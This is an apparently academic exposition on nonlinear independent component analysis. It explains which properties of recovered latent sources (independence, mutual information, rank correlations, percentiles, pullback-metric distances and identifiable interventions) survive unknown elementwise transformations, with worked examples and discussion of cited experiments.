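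The points x in the space of observations where a source has the same value form a level surface, or a level curve if there are only two measurements. The equations s(x) = c and t(x) = h(c) have the same solutions because h is one-to-one, so every recovered version of the source divides the space into the same level surfaces, and only the number attached to each surface differs. In the earlier example with x₁ = s₁ + s₂² and x₂ = s₂, the level curves of the first source are the parabolas x₁ = x₂² + c. An analyst who recovers exp(−s₁) finds the same parabolas, labelled e^(−c) instead of c.

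An event therefore survives if its definition refers to observations rather than to numbers on the scale. "Traffic between its levels at B and D" selects the same region of data space, with the same probability, in every version. "More traffic than at C" also survives once the orientation is fixed. "A traffic level above 2.5" does not, because 2.5 may correspond to a different surface in another analyst's version, or to none.

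### Independence and the strength of a relationship

A source s is independent of an observed variable v if, for all numbers a and b,

P(s ≤ a and v ≤ b) = P(s ≤ a) × P(v ≤ b).

If t = h(s), the event s ≤ a is the same as t ≤ h(a) when h is increasing and t ≥ h(a) when h is decreasing. If an event is independent of another, so is its complement, so t is independent of v exactly when s is. The same argument applies at each value of a third variable, so conditional independence also survives, even if an invertible function transforms the third variable too. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) prove this with densities in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*. Transforming each variable multiplies the joint density by one factor per variable, and each factor becomes part of that variable's own density.

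Xi and Bloem-Reddy give an application that relies only on independence. If x₁ influences x₂ but x₂ does not influence x₁, then x₁ is independent of the second source, which represents the other influences on x₂. Testing this independence can help to find the causal direction, and with unlimited data the result is the same under any invertible elementwise transformation of the source.

With finite data, an elementwise transformation can change the result of some independence tests. *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information* (2017) notes that transforming the variables generally changes several popular measures of dependence, including distance covariance. The transformation doesn't affect whether distance covariance is zero, but it can affect how large it is. An analyst can avoid this problem by replacing each variable's values with their ranks before the test.

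Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and needs no such preparation in theory. It is the average, over the joint distribution, of

log [p(s, v) / (p(s) p(v))].

Changing from s to t multiplies both p(s, v) and p(s) by |g′(t)|. The factor cancels, so the ratio for each observation and its average stay the same. *Estimating Mutual Information* gives this proof for smooth maps of both variables, and *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to all continuous one-to-one functions. In one example, two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.75 have a mutual information of 0.41 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and it stays at 0.41 when both variables are transformed to have a uniform distribution, longer tails or two peaks.

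Czyż and colleagues compared nine estimators on samples of 10,000 points and found that transformations that preserve the true mutual information can still change the estimate, even in large samples. Converting the recovered sources to ranks helps here as well, because all analysts then enter the same numbers into the estimator, apart from a possible reversal of the ranks.

These results require each transformation to act on one source at a time. *Bayesian forecasting with information theory* (2024) notes that conditional mutual information survives separate functions of two variables but may not survive a function that mixes them. For instance, if v is a noisy measurement of the first of two waiting times, the second has no mutual information with v. But in the false solution from Darmois's recipe, the total and the share both have mutual information with v.

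### Rank correlations

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares observations in pairs. It is the probability that the observation with the larger source value also has the larger v, minus the probability that it has the smaller v. An increasing h preserves the order of the source values in every pair and a decreasing h reverses it, so h can change only the sign of τ. In the example, A has less traffic than B, C and D but more pedestrians, while in each of the other seven pairs the observation with more traffic also has more pedestrians. Thus τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4 for s and −0.4 for t.

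Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is the Pearson correlation between percentiles. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) defines it for a whole population as 12 times their covariance. A decreasing h turns each percentile p, written as a fraction, into 1 − p, which reverses the sign of the covariance but does not change its size. In the example, ρ is also 0.4 for s and −0.4 for t. If both variables are recovered coordinates, two reversals cancel, as *The optimality of word lengths. Theoretical foundations and an empirical study* (2022) explains for Kendall's τ. The absolute values |τ| and |ρ| are therefore invariant.

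*Statistical dependence* (2018) notes that both correlations equal 1 if one variable is an increasing function of the other, and −1 if it is a decreasing function. Using Spearman's correlation in the MCC would therefore prevent an unknown increasing function from lowering the score. In the earlier example of a method that returns s + s³, the score would rise from about 0.66 to exactly 1. The MCC would still be poor at detecting linear mixtures.

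If some unknown increasing functions would make s and v jointly Gaussian, their rank correlation ρ also determines their Pearson correlation on that Gaussian scale, which is 2 sin(πρ/6). For example, ρ = 0.5 corresponds to about 0.52. *The Nonparanormal SKEPTIC* (2012) uses this relation to estimate correlations without estimating the functions. The analyst can check the Gaussian assumption, because elementwise transformations leave the joint distribution of the two percentiles unchanged up to reversal.

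### Differences between values of the auxiliary variable

The likelihood ratio p(s | u₁)/p(s | u₀) compares how probable the same source value is under two values of the auxiliary variable u. An invertible elementwise transformation leaves the ratio unchanged because the factor |g′(t)| again multiplies both densities and cancels. Let s be an exponential waiting time with mean 1 at u₀ and mean 1/2 at u₁, and let t = e^(−s). The recovered coordinate t is uniform between 0 and 1 at u₀ and has density 2t at u₁. The ratio is 2e^(−s) when computed from s and 2t when computed from t, and these are equal for every observation.

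Any average of a function of this ratio is also invariant. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of u₁ from u₀ is the average of the ratio's logarithm under u₁. In this example it equals ln 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19, whether computed from s or t. It is one of the f-divergences, which differ in the function they average. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves that f-divergences are invariant under maps with a positive Jacobian determinant, which for a single source means increasing functions. Taking the absolute value of the derivative, as here, extends the proof to decreasing functions. *On the Kullback-Leibler divergence between location-scale densities* (2019) states the result for every smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse.

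Von Kügelgen and colleagues use such a divergence to measure how strongly one hidden variable influences another, in models where the hidden variables need not be independent. They compare the actual joint distribution with the one that would result if the affected variable responded to an independent copy of its cause. With two variables and one arrow between them, this measure is their mutual information. The researchers prove that elementwise transformations leave the measure unchanged in larger networks too.

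A divergence shows that two distributions differ but not in which direction. To find the direction, we can draw one waiting time at u₁ and another at u₀ and compare them. The one from u₁ is longer with probability 1/3. On a reversed scale its value is larger with probability 2/3, but analysts who use the same orientation get the same probability.

### What depends on the scale

The table compares several of these invariants with ordinary descriptive statistics for the five moments. The variance and skewness use the population formulas.

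| Quantity | Computed from s | Computed from t = exp(−s) | Same on every scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment between B and D | C | C | Yes |
| Median moment | C | C | Yes |
| Kendall correlation with v | 0.40 | −0.40 | Yes, apart from sign |
| Spearman correlation with v | 0.40 | −0.40 | Yes, apart from sign |
| Pearson correlation with v | 0.40 | 0.06 | No |
| Mean | 2 | 0.31 | No |
| Moment closest to the mean | C | B | No |
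| Variance | 2 | 0.13 | No |
| Skewness | 0 | 1.13 | No |
| Step from A to B divided by step from B to C | 1 | 2.72 | No |
| Moment with the value zero | A | None | No |

The **mean** does not survive because averaging and then applying a curved function gives a different result from applying the function and then averaging. The mean of t corresponds to s = 1.16, whereas the mean of s is 2. Even the order of two means can reverse. A and E have an average traffic level of 2, and B and C have 1.5, so A and E seem busier. In t, the averages are 0.51 for A and E and 0.25 for B and C. Since a higher t means less traffic, B and C now seem busier.

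Such a comparison is safe if one group has the larger share of observations above every threshold, because that group then has the higher mean after any increasing transformation. The waiting times at u₀ and u₁ meet this condition. The two pairs of moments do not, because which one has the larger share depends on the threshold.

Variance and skewness depend on distances from the mean, and h stretches these distances by different amounts in different places. The traffic level varies more between C and E than between A and B if we measure it by s, but less if we measure it by t. The skewness of s is zero because its five values are equally spaced, and another scale may not preserve that spacing.

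The **number of modes**, or peaks in the density, can change because the density of t is p(g(t)) × |g′(t)|, and the second factor can create or remove a peak. The waiting time at u₀ has its highest density at zero, whereas t is uniform and has no peak. The two Gaussian variables of Czyż and colleagues had one joint peak before the transformation and four after it. Two peaks in the histogram of a recovered coordinate are therefore not evidence that the source has two typical states. Peaks in the likelihood ratio between two values of u would survive, because the transformation does not change the ratio at corresponding points.

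**Differential entropy**, the average of −log p(s), also depends on the stretching factor. The formula in *Renormalized Mutual Information for Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2020) implies that the entropy changes by the average of log |h′(s)|. For the waiting time at u₀ this average is −1, so the entropy falls from 1 to 0. The change cancels in mutual information, which is a difference between entropies.

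**Pearson correlation** measures how well a straight line describes a relationship, so a nonlinear transformation of either variable changes it. In the traffic data, reversing the scale should have made the correlation negative, but it stays slightly positive because moment A has by far the largest value of t and also many pedestrians. In an insurance example, *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.31 between coverage and claims in dollars, and 0.10 after taking the logarithm of coverage. The Spearman correlation is 0.41 on either scale.

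Independent variables keep a Pearson correlation of zero under every elementwise transformation for which the correlation exists. *Invariant correlation under marginal transforms* (2023) studies which other pairs keep their correlation under transformation. Restricting the transformations to increasing functions adds no pairs, except when both variables take just two values. Knowing a source's orientation therefore does little to make Pearson correlation invariant.

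**Linearity** is lost for the same reason. If an observed quantity equals 3 + 2s, it equals 3 − 2 ln t in terms of t. The transformation does preserve where the quantity switches between rising and falling. If it increases with traffic up to moment C and decreases afterwards, it has a turning point at C on every scale.

**Equal intervals** do not stay equal. A to B and B to C are both steps of 1 in s, but in t the first is 2.72 times as long as the second, and other functions can make this ratio any positive number. Which of two intervals is longer is fixed only when one contains the other, so A to C is always longer than A to B.

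The **location of zero** is arbitrary because adding a constant to a source is an elementwise transformation. A particular surface may still stand out, such as the one where the sufficient statistic peaks in Hyvärinen and Morioka's Laplacian model. Assigning zero to this surface is a convention, and so is claiming that the source is absent there.

### Percentiles as a common scale

An analyst can remove the unknown increasing function by replacing each value of a recovered coordinate with its percentile, the fraction of a reference population at or below it. If h is increasing,

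P(h(S) ≤ h(s)) = P(S ≤ s),

where S is the source value of a random observation. The percentile of t is therefore the percentile of s, whatever h may be. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same fact to similarity scores: a score's percentile among scores from shuffled data stays the same under any increasing function of all the scores. If h is decreasing, the probability on the left becomes P(S ≥ s), which is 1 − P(S ≤ s) for a continuous source.

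If we place the observation from each of the five moments in the middle of its fifth of the sample, the percentiles of s from A to E are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the percentiles of t are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If the method had returned s³ or e^s instead of exp(−s), the percentiles of t would have matched those of s exactly.

When each source is expressed in percentiles, only the order and orientations of the sources remain undetermined, so the infinite class of transformations is reduced to the n! × 2ⁿ combinations counted earlier. For n = 3 there are 6 × 8 = 48. The three percentiles, written as fractions, are the coordinates of a point in a cube with sides of length 1. Reordering the sources exchanges the axes of the cube, and reversing a source reflects the cube across the midpoint of that source's axis. Combining these operations gives the 48 symmetries of the cube.

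If replacing each percentile p with 1 − p leaves a statistic of the percentiles unchanged, then so do both increasing and decreasing functions of the variable. The dependence coefficient in *A likelihood-based coefficient for biomedical independence testing* (2026) is an example, because its formula gives the same result for a pair of probabilities and for their complements.

Anyone can compute a percentile, but it is a rank within a particular population. If waiting times are exponentially distributed, a waiting time of 1 is at the 63rd percentile in a reference population with mean 1, and at the 86th in one with mean 1/2. In a population with equal numbers of both, it is at the 75th. The step from 1 to 2 also changes, covering 23 percentile points in the first population and 12 in the second. Two analysts can therefore recover the same source perfectly and still assign different percentiles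 to the same observation if their reference populations differ, for example because one recorded the street only on Sundays.

Percentiles also don't show how far apart two amounts are. The 49th and 51st percentiles may be almost the same amount of traffic or very different amounts, depending on how often the levels between them occur.

To compare values of u, the analyst must keep the reference population fixed. If percentiles are computed separately for each hour, every source is uniform in every hour, and differences in its distribution between hours disappear. Computing percentiles once from the pooled recording preserves these differences.

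### What survives in the mixing function

The Jacobian of the mixing function f is the matrix of derivatives whose column i shows how the measurements respond to a small change in source i. If tᵢ = hᵢ(sᵢ) replaces sᵢ, the chain rule gives

new column i = gᵢ′(tᵢ) × old column i,

where gᵢ is the inverse of hᵢ. The factor is a single nonzero number for the whole column. Zeros therefore remain zeros, and nonzero entries remain nonzero. The column keeps its direction, apart from a reversal if gᵢ′ is negative, but its length changes. Reordering the sources only reorders the columns. In the notation of *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, the new Jacobian is the old one times a matrix T(s). For the remaining class, T(s) has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column.

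Take x₁ = s₁ + s₂² and x₂ = s₂ at the point s = (2, 1), and let the recovered coordinates be t₁ = exp(−s₁) and t₂ = s₂ + s₂³.

| | True column | Factor | Column in the recovered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | (1, 0) | −e² ≈ −7.39 | (−7.39, 0) |
| Source 2 | (2, 1) | 1/4 | (0.5, 0.25) |

The same entry is zero in both models, so x₂ does not respond to the first source in either. A small change in the second source also moves x₁ twice as far as x₂ in both. But the second column is the longer one in the true model and by far the shorter one in the recovered model, so an analyst cannot use column lengths to decide which source has the larger effect on the data.

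In linear ICA the factor is constant for each source, but here it can vary with the source's value, so comparing the lengths of the same column at two traffic levels is also uninformative. The comparison is valid if the traffic level is the same at both observations and only the other sources differ, because both columns then have the same factor, which cancels from the ratio of their lengths. One could determine, for example, whether a small increase in traffic from a given level affects the microphones twice as much when birdsong is loud as when it is quiet. Multiplying the lengths by the corresponding steps in t also makes them meaningful, since the products are distances in the space of observations.

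*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* uses the pattern of zeros in the Jacobian to recover sources without an auxiliary variable. Its main condition, structural sparsity, requires that for each source, there is a set of measurements that all depend on it, and no other source affects the whole set. Three microphones satisfy this condition if the first picks up sources 1 and 2, the second 2 and 3, and the third 1 and 3. Source 1 is then the only one that reaches both the first and third microphones. Under some further conditions on how the Jacobian varies, a model with no more nonzero entries than the true one can differ from it only by a reordering and an elementwise transformation. Sparsity cannot narrow the choice further, because the remaining models all have the same number of zeros.

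## Distances and angles measured in the space of observations

We can measure a change in a recovered coordinate by how far it moves the observation, which gives a length that does not depend on the coordinate's units. To compute this length, we choose a path in the recovered coordinates, use the decoder (the fitted mixing function) to turn closely spaced points along it into observations, and add up the distances between successive observations. If a rise in traffic moves the microphone readings by 3 millivolts, it does so whether the analyst recovered the traffic level s or exp(−s).

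### The pullback metric

Let J be the Jacobian of the decoder at some point. A small step v in the coordinates moves the observation by approximately Jv, and the squared length of this movement is

|Jv|² = vᵀ JᵀJ v,

where ᵀ denotes the transpose. The matrix G = JᵀJ is the pullback metric. Its i-th diagonal entry is the squared length of column i of J, and its other entries are the dot products between columns. As Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2022), in *Pulling back information geometry*, explain, adding up the small steps along a path s(τ), with τ running from 0 to 1, gives its length as an integral,

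L = ∫ √(ṡᵀ G ṡ) dτ,

where ṡ is the rate at which the coordinates change along the path. The geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them. The same matrix gives angles, since the cosine of the angle between two small steps u and v is uᵀGv divided by the product of their lengths. It also gives volumes, because a small box in the coordinates decodes to a region whose volume is √(det G) times that of the box.

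Contrastive methods such as time-contrastive learning do not produce a decoder. But if the learned function h is invertible and has as many outputs as there are measurements, J is the inverse of the Jacobian of h.

### Polar coordinates

Suppose the sources are a radius r between 1 and 3 and an angle θ between 1 and 4 radians, and the measurements are x₁ = r cos θ and x₂ = r sin θ. The columns of J are (cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ). They are perpendicular, so G is diagonal, with entries 1 and r². A small change dr in the radius moves the observation a distance dr, and a small change dθ in the angle moves it a distance r dθ.

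If the method returns φ = θ³ instead of θ, a small change dφ corresponds to a change of dφ/(3θ²) in the angle, so the second entry of G becomes r²/(9θ⁴) and the length of the change is r dφ/(3θ²). Adding up these lengths from φ = 8 to φ = 27 gives r × (3 − 2) = r, the same length as when θ rises from 2 to 3.

| Radius | Change in θ | Change in θ³ | Length of the decoded path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 8 | 1 |
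| 1 | 2 to 3 | 8 to 27 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | 8 to 27 | 3 |

At radius 1, steps of 7 and 19 in φ have the same length in the observations, so an analyst who recovered φ can still discover that the two changes are equally large. But the same change in angle is three times as long at radius 3 as at radius 1, and no function of the angle alone can remove this difference. A coordinate therefore has a single scale only if its diagonal entry in G depends on no other coordinate. The radius meets this condition because its entry is 1 at every angle. An analyst who recovered r² or ln r could use decoded lengths to convert it back to r, up to direction and a constant.

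The shortest path between two observations that differ in only one source can change other sources along the way. At radius 2, increasing the angle from 2 to 3 radians traces an arc of length 2. The straight line between the same endpoints has length 4 sin(0.5), or about 1.92, and the radius falls to about 1.76 at its midpoint. The geodesic distance is the length of this line, so it differs from the arc length, which measures the effect of changing the angle alone.

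### Lengths in equivalent models

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, prove that all equivalent models agree on these measurements. Two models are equivalent here if they give the data the same distribution. The decoders must be smooth and meet four further conditions:

1. The latent space, the set of possible coordinate values, is compact (closed and bounded).
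2. The decoder is injective, so different latent points give different observations.
3. The Jacobian has full column rank, so every small step in the coordinates moves the observation.
4. All decoders that the model allows have the same set of possible outputs.

Their first theorem covers lengths of curves, angles, areas, volumes and curvature, and their second covers geodesic distance. The main idea takes only a few lines. Let f_a and f_b be the decoders of two equivalent models, and let A = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a convert the first model's coordinates into the second's. If γ is a path in the first latent space, A(γ) is the corresponding path in the second, and

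f_b(A(γ)) = f_a(γ).

A path in one model and its image under A in the other decode to the same curve among the observations, so they have the same length. Since A matches the two models' paths one-to-one, the shortest paths between corresponding points also have the same length.

This argument does not use the independence of the sources, so even the false sources from Darmois's construction give the right distances. In the example of the two waiting times, where x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂, we can compare the observations (4, 3) and (4, 1).

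| Recovered coordinates | First observation | Second observation | Euclidean distance between latent points | Geodesic distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ and s₂ | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | 2.83 | 2 |
| ln s₁ and s₂² | (0, 9) | (1.10, 1) | 8.08 | 2 |
| Total and share | (4, 0.75) | (4, 0.25) | 0.50 | 2 |

We could have found the distance of 2 here without a model, because there are as many measurements as sources and the straight line between the observations stays within the possible values. Geodesic distance is more useful when there are more measurements than sources, so that the possible observations form a curve or curved surface. If one source moves two measurements along a semicircle of radius 1, the ends of the semicircle are 2 apart in a straight line but π apart along the curve. Syrota and colleagues stress that they use the straight-line distance between observations only for infinitesimal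 steps along the surface.

We can't tell from geodesic distance alone which source changed. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that their approach provides no preferred coordinates, which makes it hard to apply to causal questions about independent factors. Nonlinear ICA provides such coordinates up to order and elementwise transformation. A path that changes only one source is then the same path in every equivalent model, so its length measures that source's effect on the data.

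Geodesic distance can also be used to define an average. The Fréchet mean of a set of observations is the latent point with the smallest average squared geodesic distance to them. The ordinary mean of a coordinate depends on its scale, but Fréchet means correspond to the same observations in all equivalent models. A set can have more than one Fréchet mean. For example, if the possible observations form a circle, two opposite points have two means, halfway between them on either side.

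### Euclidean distance between latent points

The Euclidean distances in the table differ because the maps between the models stretch the latent space unevenly. Syrota and colleagues show that Euclidean latent distance can equal the pullback distance only if the decoder maps the latent space onto a flat surface. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube is flat in this sense, but a sphere is not. When the two distances are equal, the only maps between equivalent models are translations, rotations and reflections.

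Euclidean distance can be identifiable without a flat surface. Under the assumptions of nonlinear ICA, analysts who express every source in percentiles of a fixed population can differ only in the order and orientation of the sources, which do not affect Euclidean distance. They would therefore agree on the distance between two sets of percentiles even if the decoder's surface were curved, although that distance would not measure the size of a change in the observations. The conclusion that any approach that makes Euclidean distance identifiable must implicitly require a flat surface is too strong, because its proof assumes from the start that the Euclidean and pullback metrics are the same.

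### Distances after retraining

Trained models are never exactly equivalent, so Syrota and colleagues tested whether geodesic distances are more stable than Euclidean ones when training starts from a different random seed. In each of two experiments, they trained 30 models and measured both distances for the same 100 random pairs of test images. For each pair and each type of distance, they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across models divided by the mean.

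| | MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Handwritten digits, three classes | Faces of celebrities |
| Model | Variational autoencoder with an injective decoder | Convolutional variational autoencoder, not necessarily injective |
| Latent dimensions | 2 | 64 |
| t-statistic, geodesic against Euclidean variation | −8.64 | −22.33 |

In both experiments the coefficients for geodesic distance had a lower mean and a smaller spread. The paper plots them as histograms without stating the means, so the exact improvement is not reported. Both p-values are 1.00 because the null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less. The t-statistics are far enough below zero to be strong evidence against the opposite hypothesis, although failing to reject the null hypothesis does not by itself confirm it. This evidence is probably weaker than the t-statistics suggest, because the distances for all 100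 pairs come from the same 30 models and so are not independent.

The experiments also did not measure the exact length in the theorem. A smooth decoder gives outputs even for latent points far from any data, and *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (2018) shows that shortest paths then cut across holes in the data. In the polar example, the shortest allowed path between angles 2 and 3 at radius 1 follows the inner edge and has length 1. A decoder that continued smoothly to smaller radii would allow a shortcut of length 0.96. To discourage such shortcuts, Syrota and colleagues trained eight decoders, which tend to disagree where data are scarce. They searched for the smooth curve that minimizes the sum of squared steps, decoding the two ends of each step with randomly chosen decoders.

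The expected squared step is then the squared distance between the average outputs plus the decoders' variances at the two ends of the step. These variances do not shrink when the program divides a path into smaller steps, so the total depends on the number of steps. If the reported distances include this added variance, and its contribution is similar in every run, it raises the mean distance and lowers the coefficient of variation, an effect that is absent for Euclidean distance.

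The method comes from *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg, 2024). They also used 30 seeds and 100 pairs, and found that the method gave more stable distances than an earlier way of representing uncertainty, on images of digits and clothing. They did not compare it with a single decoder without added uncertainty, so it remains unclear how much JᵀJ itself contributes.

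Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, compared models with different assumptions about the latent variables by training variational autoencoders with either a Gaussian prior or a learned one. The models did not fit the data equally well, yet their pullback distances had correlations above 0.97 on both digits and clothing, while the correlations between Euclidean distances were only 0.71 for digits and 0.61 for clothing. Correlation does not depend on overall scale, so these results show agreement only about relative distances. To save computation, the researchers also measured the lengths of straight lines in the latent space instead of finding shortest paths. These lengths are upper bounds on geodesic distance and are not exactly identifiable, because a straight line in one model is generally a curve in another.

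The same researchers then used distances to match the two models' representations of the same images, without knowing which representations came from the same image. With pullback distances, the correct match ranked first for at least 99% of test images. When they used Euclidean distances for the matching step between models with different priors, the figures were 35% and 68%. This is good evidence that the shared distances are accurate enough to be useful, at least for small images.

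### The choice of metric for the observations

Equivalent models give the same length only after the analyst has chosen how to measure distance between observations. In the polar example, suppose we record x₂ in millimetres instead of centimetres, which makes its values ten times as large. At an angle of π/2, a small change in angle changes only x₁, so its length stays the same. At an angle of π, it changes only x₂, so its length becomes ten times as large. Even the ratio between two lengths can therefore depend on the units of measurement. The general pullback metric is JᵀMJ, where the matrix M defines squared distance between nearby observations and is the identity in the ordinary Euclidean case.

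For images, the usual choice is to compare brightness pixel by pixel. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) argues that such distances disagree with human perception and are highly sensitive to changes people cannot see. The pullback metric has the same weakness. A researcher can also choose M for a particular purpose. For example, *Geometrically Enriched Latent Spaces* (2020) demonstrates a metric that makes shortest paths between faces favour images of blond people. Arvanitidis and colleagues instead use the Fisher–Rao metric to compare the probability distributions that the decoder assigns to observations. This metric suits categories and other data for which subtraction makes little sense. They note that it follows from the chosen distribution family, so it can be seen as a modelling decision. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic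 Representations* (2025) reports that, for classifiers, even the choice of output space affects the result.

In their 2025 paper, Syrota and colleagues consider whether having to choose a metric merely replaces one difficult problem with another. They argue that the choice is much easier because most data come with units of measurement, and that stating it makes an analysis more transparent. This is convincing for two identical microphones that both record volts. It helps less if one instrument records degrees and another kilograms, because units alone don't determine how many degrees should count as much as one kilogram. Pixel brightness has a clear unit, but pixel distance can still be a poor measure of how different two faces look. Still, the analyst can inspect and defend a choice about the measurements, whereas the units of a recovered coordinate are set arbitrarily during training.

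### Smooth and one-to-one decoders

A decoder can be smooth and have a full-rank Jacobian everywhere but violate the theorem's assumptions. Suppose a single coordinate z between 0 and 7 produces the measurements (cos z, sin z). Since a full turn is about 6.28, z = 0.2 and z = 6.48 give the same observation. If the encoder returns 0.2 for that observation, its distance along the circle to the observation at z = 1 is 0.8, but if the encoder returns 6.48, the distance is 5.48. Two models could therefore fit the data equally well and assign different distances to the same pair of observations. The proof fails because f_b⁻¹ has more than one possible value at some observations.

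Syrota and colleagues consider most of their assumptions technical. The key exception is injectivity, which variational autoencoders need not satisfy. They first suggest using an architecture that guarantees it, as in the MNIST experiment, and note that normalizing flows also satisfy the condition because they build the decoder from invertible steps. For ordinary variational autoencoders, they rely on the CelebA result and hope that a future theorem will need only a weaker form of injectivity. The CelebA result shows that distances can be more stable without a guarantee of injectivity, but it does not show that the decoder was injective or that the distances were correct.

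The other conditions are easier to meet. Syrota and colleagues checked after training that the CelebA decoder's Jacobian had full rank. They consider compactness a purely technical condition, since one can consider only the range of numbers a computer can represent. Smoothness depends on the network's activation functions. The ReLU function has a kink at zero, where the Jacobian can jump, while the ELU function used for CelebA has a continuous first derivative at its standard setting. Lengths and angles require only first derivatives, but curvature requires second derivatives, which ELU lacks at zero.

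## Which uses of a recovered coordinate do not depend on its units

An analyst usually puts a recovered coordinate to some use, such as changing its value and decoding the result, or testing whether it depends on another variable. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call any such computation a task and divide it into two steps. The selection step chooses latent points, typically by encoding some observations. The output step computes a result from these points, the observations and the fitted model. A task is identifiable if, for any observations, all models that give the data the same distribution produce the same result.

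To test a task, take an indeterminacy transformation A, which converts the latent points of a model with mixing function f into those of an equivalent model with mixing function f ∘ A⁻¹. The task is identifiable if and only if its result is the same in both models for every such A. Two conditions together are enough:

1. If the selection step chooses the points z in the original model, it chooses A(z) in the equivalent one.
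2. The output step gives the same result for the original model with the points z as for the equivalent model with the points A(z).

Encoding an observation always meets the first condition, because the inverse of f ∘ A⁻¹ maps x to A(f⁻¹(x)). A task can also be identifiable without meeting both conditions. For example, if a measurement never depends on a particular source, this holds at every latent point in every equivalent model, so any choice of point gives the right answer.

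An identifiable task may still be useless. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance that equals 1 for any two different latent points and 0 for identical ones. This distance is the same in all equivalent models, but it can't be used to tell how similar two different points are.

### Setting, adding and comparing amounts

In the earlier example of two waiting times, x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. Suppose now that s₁ has an exponential distribution with mean 1. One lab has recovered s₁ and s₂, while another has an equally good model, the log model, with ln s₁ and s₂. Both labs start from the observation (5, 3), where s₁ = 2, apply the same instruction to their first recovered coordinate, and decode the result. Some instructions also use a second observation, (9, 1), where s₁ = 8.

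| Instruction for the first coordinate | Decoded with s₁ | Decoded with ln s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to 1 | (4, 3) | (5.72, 3) |
| Add 1 | (6, 3) | (8.44, 3) |
| Set it to its mean | (4, 3) | (3.56, 3) |
| Move it halfway to its value at (9, 1) | (8, 3) | (7, 3) |
| Set it to its median | (3.69, 3) | (3.69, 3) |
| Set it to its 90th percentile | (5.30, 3) | (5.30, 3) |
| Give it its value at (9, 1) | (11, 3) | (11, 3) |

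The effect of setting a coordinate to a fixed number depends on its units, because the number 1 stands for a waiting time of e, or about 2.72, in the log model and a waiting time of 1 in the other. The value −1 is ordinary in the log model but impossible in the other. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that an intervention in a causal model of latent variables can take this form. Ablation can too, as when a researcher sets a coordinate to zero to see what depends on it, which in the log model means a waiting time of 1. Using the coordinate's median instead of zero avoids the problem, but using its mean does not.

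Researchers often demonstrate what a coordinate controls by encoding an image, increasing the coordinate in fixed steps and decoding each result. In the model that uses s₁, adding 1 changes the waiting time from 2 to 3, which decodes to (6, 3). In the log model, adding 1 raises the coordinate from ln 2 to ln 2 + 1. The waiting time is then 2e, or about 5.44, which decodes to (8.44, 3).

The log model multiplies every waiting time by 2.72, whereas the other adds 1 to it. A smaller step in the log model can't remove the difference. To turn 2 into 3, the step would have to be ln(3/2), or about 0.41, but to turn 8 into 9 it would have to be ln(9/8), or about 0.12. For two models to agree on every shift from every starting point, the function h that converts one coordinate into the other must satisfy

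h(s + δ) = h(s) + δ for all s and δ.

If zero is a possible value, setting s = 0 gives h(δ) = h(0) + δ, so h can only add a constant. In linear ICA, where h is a straight line, the labs agree up to direction if they add one standard deviation instead of 1. Here they would still disagree. The standard deviation is 1 for s₁ and 1.28 for ln s₁, so the log model would multiply the waiting time by 3.61 and decode to (10.21, 3).

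Part of the demonstration does not depend on the coordinate's units. If both labs sweep the coordinate through its whole range, they decode the same set of observations, in which x₁ varies and x₂ stays at 3. They can therefore agree that this coordinate affects only x₁, but not on whether one step has a larger effect at the upper end of the range than at the lower end.

Whether one coordinate is larger than another depends on their units, even without an intervention. At the observation (3, 1), the waiting times are 2 and 1, so one lab reports that the first coordinate is larger. The log model gives 0.69 and 1, so the other lab reports that the second is larger. For the same reason, the recovered coordinates alone cannot show that there was more traffic than birdsong at noon. If the labs match the directions of their coordinates, they could agree that traffic was at its 90th percentile and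 birdsong at its 40th, but this compares how unusual the two levels were, not how loud.

### Swaps, percentiles, independence and observed directions

Copying a coordinate's value from one observation to another is an identifiable task because it needs no number from outside the model. Suppose two observations have sources (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂). A lab that has recovered the sources themselves replaces a₁ with b₁ and decodes the result to f(b₁, a₂). A lab whose coordinates are h₁(s₁) and h₂(s₂) forms the latent point (h₁(b₁), h₂(a₂)). Its decoder undoes h₁ and h₂ before applying f, so it also produces f(b₁, a₂), even if h₁ reverses the direction of the first coordinate.

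The labs must first match the order of their coordinates so that they change the same source. The swap also requires that each coordinate depend on only one source. In the false model, whose coordinates are the total and the second source's share, (5, 3) has a total of 5 and a share of 0.6. Replacing that total with the 9 from (9, 1) produces (9, 5.4), which changes both waiting times, whereas swapping only the first waiting time would produce (11, 3).

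Swapping a coordinate between two observations can also create a combination of source values that never occurs. This can happen when the observations come from different values of the auxiliary variable u and the sources' ranges change with u. Equivalent models need not agree on such a combination, because it lies outside the data. If both observations come from the same value of u, the new combination is possible because the sources are conditionally independent given u.

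Researchers who study neural networks already use swaps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes running a network on one input, recording the value of a variable, and then restoring that value while the network runs on another input. Interpolating between two recorded values is riskier because the halfway point depends on the scale, as the table shows.

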